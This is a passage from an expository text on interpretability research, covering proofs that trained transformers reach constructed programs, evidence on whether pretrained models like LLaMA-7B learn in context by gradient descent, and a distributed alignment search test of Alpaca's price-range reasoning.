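The assumptions are again strong. The network is a single linear attention layer with specially chosen starting weights, and one block of its weights stays at zero. The required problem size also grows very fast as the guarantee becomes more precise. Both n and d must be at least a constant times exp(log⁴(1/ε)), where ε is the permitted relative error. When ε is 0.1, this expression is more than a trillion. Cai and Cao note that a much looser guarantee is enough to show that the network converges faster than gradient descent.

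Similar proofs exist for some tasks other than regression. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher that averages the tokens at certain fixed positions and then applies a matrix. In RASP, this would be a `select` that depends only on positions, followed by an `aggregate` and an elementwise operation. They prove that a one-layer transformer trained only on the teacher's outputs recovers the teacher's parameters. But the transformer's attention can depend only on positions, so it has the same form as the teacher before training begins. Together, the proofs show that training can reach a constructed program in networks whose design allows few alternatives.

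### Do pretrained models learn by gradient descent?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that researchers were confusing the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt with the claim that models pretrained on ordinary text do so. Constructing such weights proves the first claim, but networks trained only on regression provide little evidence for the second.

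Some of their evidence against the second claim concerns weights. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, the construction's query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero, so LLaMA-7B doesn't have the constructed weights. It could still run the same algorithm, because changing the coordinates the network uses to store inputs and outputs would fill in most of the zeros without changing the computation.

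A better argument uses the order of the examples. An ordinary gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles with their topics, in ten different orders. Its output probabilities changed considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that do depend on order. So the model can't be running plain gradient descent exactly, though it could be running something similar that gives some positions more weight than others.

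They also compared prompting with actual gradient descent. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples that they would otherwise have put in the prompt, and compared the ten most probable tokens under each method. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples also gave poor accuracy, which improved with 512:

| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
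|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Whether a speaker is committed to a claim (CB) | 39% | 72% |
| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

The model did about as well with far fewer examples in its prompt as it did after fine-tuning on 512 examples. This is good evidence against the idea that prompting amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It's weaker evidence against the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, where gradient descent adjusts a small linear model represented in the network's internal states without changing the network's weights. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a gap between prompting and fine-tuning. But they could not test every part of the network that might contain such a small model, and concluded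 that the question remains open.

### A program tested directly

Researchers can also write down a program and test whether a language model's internal states match it. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They gave it a price and asked whether the price was between two limits. They then used a version of distributed alignment search to look for the variables of four programs:

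| Program | Variables it computes on the way | Match with Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| One limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | Good |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | Good |
| Distance | How far the price is from the midpoint between the limits | Clearly worse |
| Range | The two limits together, as a single item | Clearly worse |

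An interchange can distinguish an intermediate variable from the final answer. Suppose the limits are $2 and $6. The program answers no for a price of $1, which is too low, and no for $7, which is too high. If we copy the result of the lower-limit check from the $7 case into the $1 case, both checks pass and the program answers yes. Copying a state that held only the final answer could not produce this change, because both original answers were no.

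The matches also held up when the researchers changed the inputs and the instructions. Two of the four programs matched much less well, so the search evidently couldn't make every program fit.

The experiment doesn't quite settle which program Alpaca runs. The two successful programs share a variable, so their successes aren't independent. Their variables are also yes-or-no facts, while the other two programs use amounts of money, which may be harder for a rotation to isolate. The later work on parasite features also gives a reason to test absurd alternatives, such as a program that approves only prices with an even number of cents.

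### Why training on text may lead to different programs

When a network is trained only on regression, every training sequence consists of examples of a new rule. The network can't succeed by memorizing old rules, and it can use all its capacity for a method that works on new ones. Shen and colleagues point out that such training also fits the network to a single input format. Ordinary text has no fixed format, and no one selects it to teach a particular method of learning from examples.

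A language model can often use what it learned in training instead. Given news articles labelled "sports" and "business", it may only need to recognize the task, because it has already learned what those words mean. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be why a few examples in a prompt work better than fine-tuning on them. In a regression task, the model hasn't learned the hidden weights beforehand, so it has nothing comparable to recognize.

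A language model also gains less from an exact method. Olsson and colleagues note that arithmetic makes up so little of ordinary text that learning it hardly affects the model's average loss. A rule of thumb that makes the right answer somewhat more likely helps immediately, and the model can learn others later. A complete program for carrying digits might be more accurate, but nothing in particular pushes gradient descent to replace a collection of rules that already works on most of the sums in the training data.

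Parts of a language model also serve many purposes, and their roles can change during training. We would have no reason to expect either from a program written for one task. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude reused some of its addition components in other contexts, such as working out the year of a journal volume. Many attention heads in the Pythia models changed from performing induction to computing function vectors.

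But variety can also favor simple programs, because it rules out narrow shortcuts. Induction heads may be so common because nearly every kind of text contains repetition, which makes a single short copying program useful almost everywhere.
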